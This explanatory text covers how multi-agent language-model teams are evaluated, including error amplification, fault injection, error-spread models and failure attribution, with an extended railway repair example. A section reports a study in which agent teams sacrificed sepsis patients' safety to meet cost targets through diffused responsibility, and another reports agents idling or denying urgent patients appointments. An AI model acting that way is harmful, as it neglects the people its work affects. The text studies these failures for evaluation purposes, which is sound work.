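A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the results, and continues until it finishes. In a team, several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. The engineers don't know in advance which agents will message each other, whereas in the railway's pipeline they know that the detector passes its crops to the classifiers.

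Suppose that the railway uses such a team to plan repairs. A coordinator reads the vehicle's log, asks one agent to look up earlier faults and another to check the timetable, and a third agent writes the work order. This team differs from a fixed pipeline in several ways:

- The agents exchange free text, not images or lists of numbers.
- The coordinator decides during the run which agents to call, in what order and how often.
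- The agents use tools, so a mistake can change a file or a booking as well as the next message.
- The agents may be copies of one model with different instructions, in which case they tend to make the same errors.

### Why a distance limit doesn't work

Local robustness depends on a distance limit ε, but there is no agreed way to measure distance between texts. Adding "not" to "the track is safe" changes only four characters but reverses the meaning, while "trains can run here" shares no words with the original but means much the same. An engineer could measure the distance between embeddings instead, but there is still no agreed ε within which two messages should lead to the same work order.

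A proof about several networks also requires a list of the connections between them. An agent team makes its connections as it runs, and one changed word in the log could lead the coordinator to skip the timetable check. Researchers can draw a graph of the calls after a run, but the next run may produce a different one.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same log can produce different work orders. F(x) is then not a single output, and a team can fail to meet the definition even when x' and x are identical. Evaluators can instead compare p(x) and p(x'), the probabilities that the team succeeds with the original and the changed input. Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. If a team succeeds in 21 of 30 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and for the difference between two such success rates it is about 23 points.

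### What evaluators measure instead

Four measures are common:

- **Success rate** is the share of repeated runs in which the team completes the task. Where runs have a score, evaluators may also report the 10th percentile, which shows how bad the worst tenth of runs are.
- **Resilience** is the drop in success rate when the evaluator makes one agent faulty.
- **Error spread** is the share of agents that have adopted a planted error after a given number of rounds, or the size of the error's effect on the final answer.
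- **Error amplification** is the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent with the same task and budget: A = E_team / E_single.

If a single agent fails in 20% of runs and the team in 15%, A is 0.75, meaning the team fails a quarter less often. If a faulty timetable agent raises the team's failure rate to 40%, the drop in its success rate is 25 percentage points. The team is therefore more reliable than a single agent in normal conditions but less reliable when one member is faulty.

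A team of agents and the single agent it is compared with must have the same total computing budget. Four agents with a full budget each can do four times as much work, so any advantage could come from the extra computing.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Independent agents worked alone, and the software joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. The third column below follows from the success rates:

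| Structure | Success rate | Error amplification | "Trace-level" amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the run logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams have a value of 17.2, but their failure rate is only 18% higher, not 17 times as high. The estimate did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

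The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research company filings, news and operations separately. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 56.8%, while independent teams scored 17.0%.

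Teams can also correct errors. Teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more.

The teams and single agents may not have had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) as single agents, although the two had almost the same success rate. The shared budget therefore probably leaves out some of the text agents use to coordinate, which would make the comparison too favourable to teams.

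### When nobody is responsible for safety

A team can complete its task and still act less safely than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500. Both goals together are impossible, because even software that treats only 27 patients, all with sepsis, costs

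(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The safety score is the share of sepsis patients that the software treats. The agents can score low because they gave up safety to save money, not because they lacked skill.

The team had a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same Claude model, and the coders couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative added to the plain team's average safety score:

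| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |

Since no score can exceed 100%, the first row implies that the plain Mythos Preview team caught less than 16% of sepsis patients on average. The gaps for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 are small enough to be due to chance.

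The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. With both in place, the team using Mythos Preview scored about 25 points higher than the single agent, probably at a much higher cost per patient. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

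Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they noticed fewer missed cases, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels. The safety lead provides better evidence of cause because the researchers chose which teams had one.

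In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The same three behaviours explained only 16% of the average gap, a share that was not statistically significant. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will handle another.

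### Agents that share a resource

Agents often work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, as a share of the best possible outcome:

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Team with the best remedy |
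|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

The causes varied. In the computing-budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first raised the scores. In the clinic task, many agents offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment, and stricter booking instructions corrected this. The last column shows that teams can avoid the loss, but it does not show that they are better than coordinators, because the coordinators did not receive the same extra instructions.

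More communication doesn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, four of the five models did as well or better when the agents couldn't message each other. Opus 5 scored 81.0% without messaging and 69.5% with it.

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The team's agents sent the request to the agent that completed the order in 94% to 99% of runs, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the check, so the check added about 28 percentage points. Testing a remedy only on failed runs requires this kind of control because some of them will succeed on a rerun by chance.

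Repeating runs also uses many tokens. Paliskara and colleagues calculate that running 74 of the scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion.

Testing agents individually can miss a coordination problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete with a shared resource. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions, using either the same number for all nine agents in a group or a different number for each. Across its 24 groups, each condition used the same full set of instructions. Agents running a model called Sol requested the option labelled A 160 times out of 216 when their group had a common number and 158 times when the numbers differed. But groups with a common number completed 5.12 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers.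 The different numbers probably helped otherwise identical agents make different choices. They did not help agents running a model called Haiku, which chose A every time.

### Faulty agents and lost messages

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests six systems, each with one agent made faulty by rewriting its instructions or planting errors in its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where messages go one way down a chain, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the drops may be different sizes for current agents.

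*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of more than 29,000 runs, ranked team structures differently. When messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

Alternative sources of information can explain both rankings. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the top agent received several versions of an answer and could reject a bad one. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from the step where agents hand over evidence for a final check. At that step, the checking agent could get the evidence by another route. The number of separate routes an agent has to the information it needs is therefore more informative than a label such as "hierarchical".

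About a fifth of the failures in Zhou and colleagues' study produced no immediate sign that something had gone wrong, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. For example, a repair agent that receives only half the timetable may write a readable work order that schedules repairs while trains are running.

Planted errors can also improve results. Huang and colleagues measured a gain of up to 12.1% in a system where two agents debate and a third judges, possibly because an obvious mistake leads the debaters to check their answers more carefully. Letting agents challenge each other's messages and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to faulty agents.

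Making one agent faulty doesn't test for a common cause, such as an error in an input that all the agents share. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of team that answered questions from several documents. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average, while the same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. For the repair team, an error in the vehicle's log would probably be more dangerous than an error in one agent's message.

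### Predicting how errors spread

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict a team's response from its members' responses. They ran each task with and without a planted error and measured how much the error changed each agent's input and output. They multiplied the agents' responses along each path through the team and added the products across paths. If one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 40% of the original error reaches the end.

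This method resembles the composition bound for pipelines, but it provides no guarantee because it uses typical responses instead of worst cases. Its predictions ranked conditions well, correlating at about 0.84 with the measured effects. They were less accurate about the size of an effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for a method that used a single multiplier for the whole team.

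*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection. Let s(t) list each agent's chance of holding the error after t rounds, β the rate at which an agent adopts the error from another, δ the rate at which agents drop it, and A the table of who sends messages to whom. While few agents hold the error,

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged. The error grows if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in size, a measure of how connected the team is. For nine agents that all talk to each other, ρ is 8. If eight agents talk only to a coordinator, it is √8, or about 2.8. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the error spreads in the first team (0.8 > 0.5) but dies out in the second (0.28 < 0.5).

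In the paper's experiments, however, errors spread quickly through teams with a central agent and more slowly through decentralised ones. The adoption rate may therefore be higher for messages from a coordinator than for messages from a peer. In Kim and colleagues' teams, by contrast, the coordinator cross-checked the other agents' work, and trace-level amplification was lower than in decentralised teams. A coordinator can stop an error by checking it or spread it by passing it on, so a team's structure alone does not determine whether errors spread.

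### Finding the agent at fault

To repair a team, engineers need to know which agent caused a failure and when. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Researchers score a method in two ways:

- **Agent accuracy** is the share of failed runs in which the method names the right agent.
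- **Step accuracy** is the share in which it names the right step.

Agent accuracy is easier to achieve. If the coordinator wrote half the messages in a log, a method can correctly identify the coordinator as the agent at fault without finding the mistake.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems and had people label the agent and step at fault. The best method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts any step within a fixed distance of the right one. An approximate location may be enough for an engineer who can read the surrounding messages.

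As in a pipeline, a failure may have more than one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows a log to have several failure-inducing steps, and also scores an attribution method's explanation and suggested correction. In practice, engineers often don't know the right answer to the task, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds it from the methods in most of its tests.

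When researchers plant a fault, they know where it is, so the cause of the failure is not in dispute. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 logs of runs with planted faults, covering ten types of fault in five systems. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent at a time, and their method identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at changes in each agent. In a separate test, they restored the original instructions of the one agent that the method selected. This raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% that the team achieved before it was altered. The method compares each run with a reference run of the same task, which engineers may not have when a deployed system fails.

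### Official guidance

Official work on agents in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned governance and security. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closest to addressing interacting agents. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026) has sections on multi-agent setups and on systemic and multi-agent risks, but it is not a test standard. IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agentic applications when Singapore launched the first version in January 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

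The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses. These controls protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, so they could help prevent tampering with messages between agents. They don't measure whether a team still works after a message goes missing.

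In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on agent security, saying that the replies could inform evaluation methods and technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). It has since launched a standards initiative that aims for agents to work securely on behalf of their users and interoperate smoothly (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). Interoperability standards could make evaluation easier if they lead to a common log format that lets engineers trace an error between agents from different suppliers.
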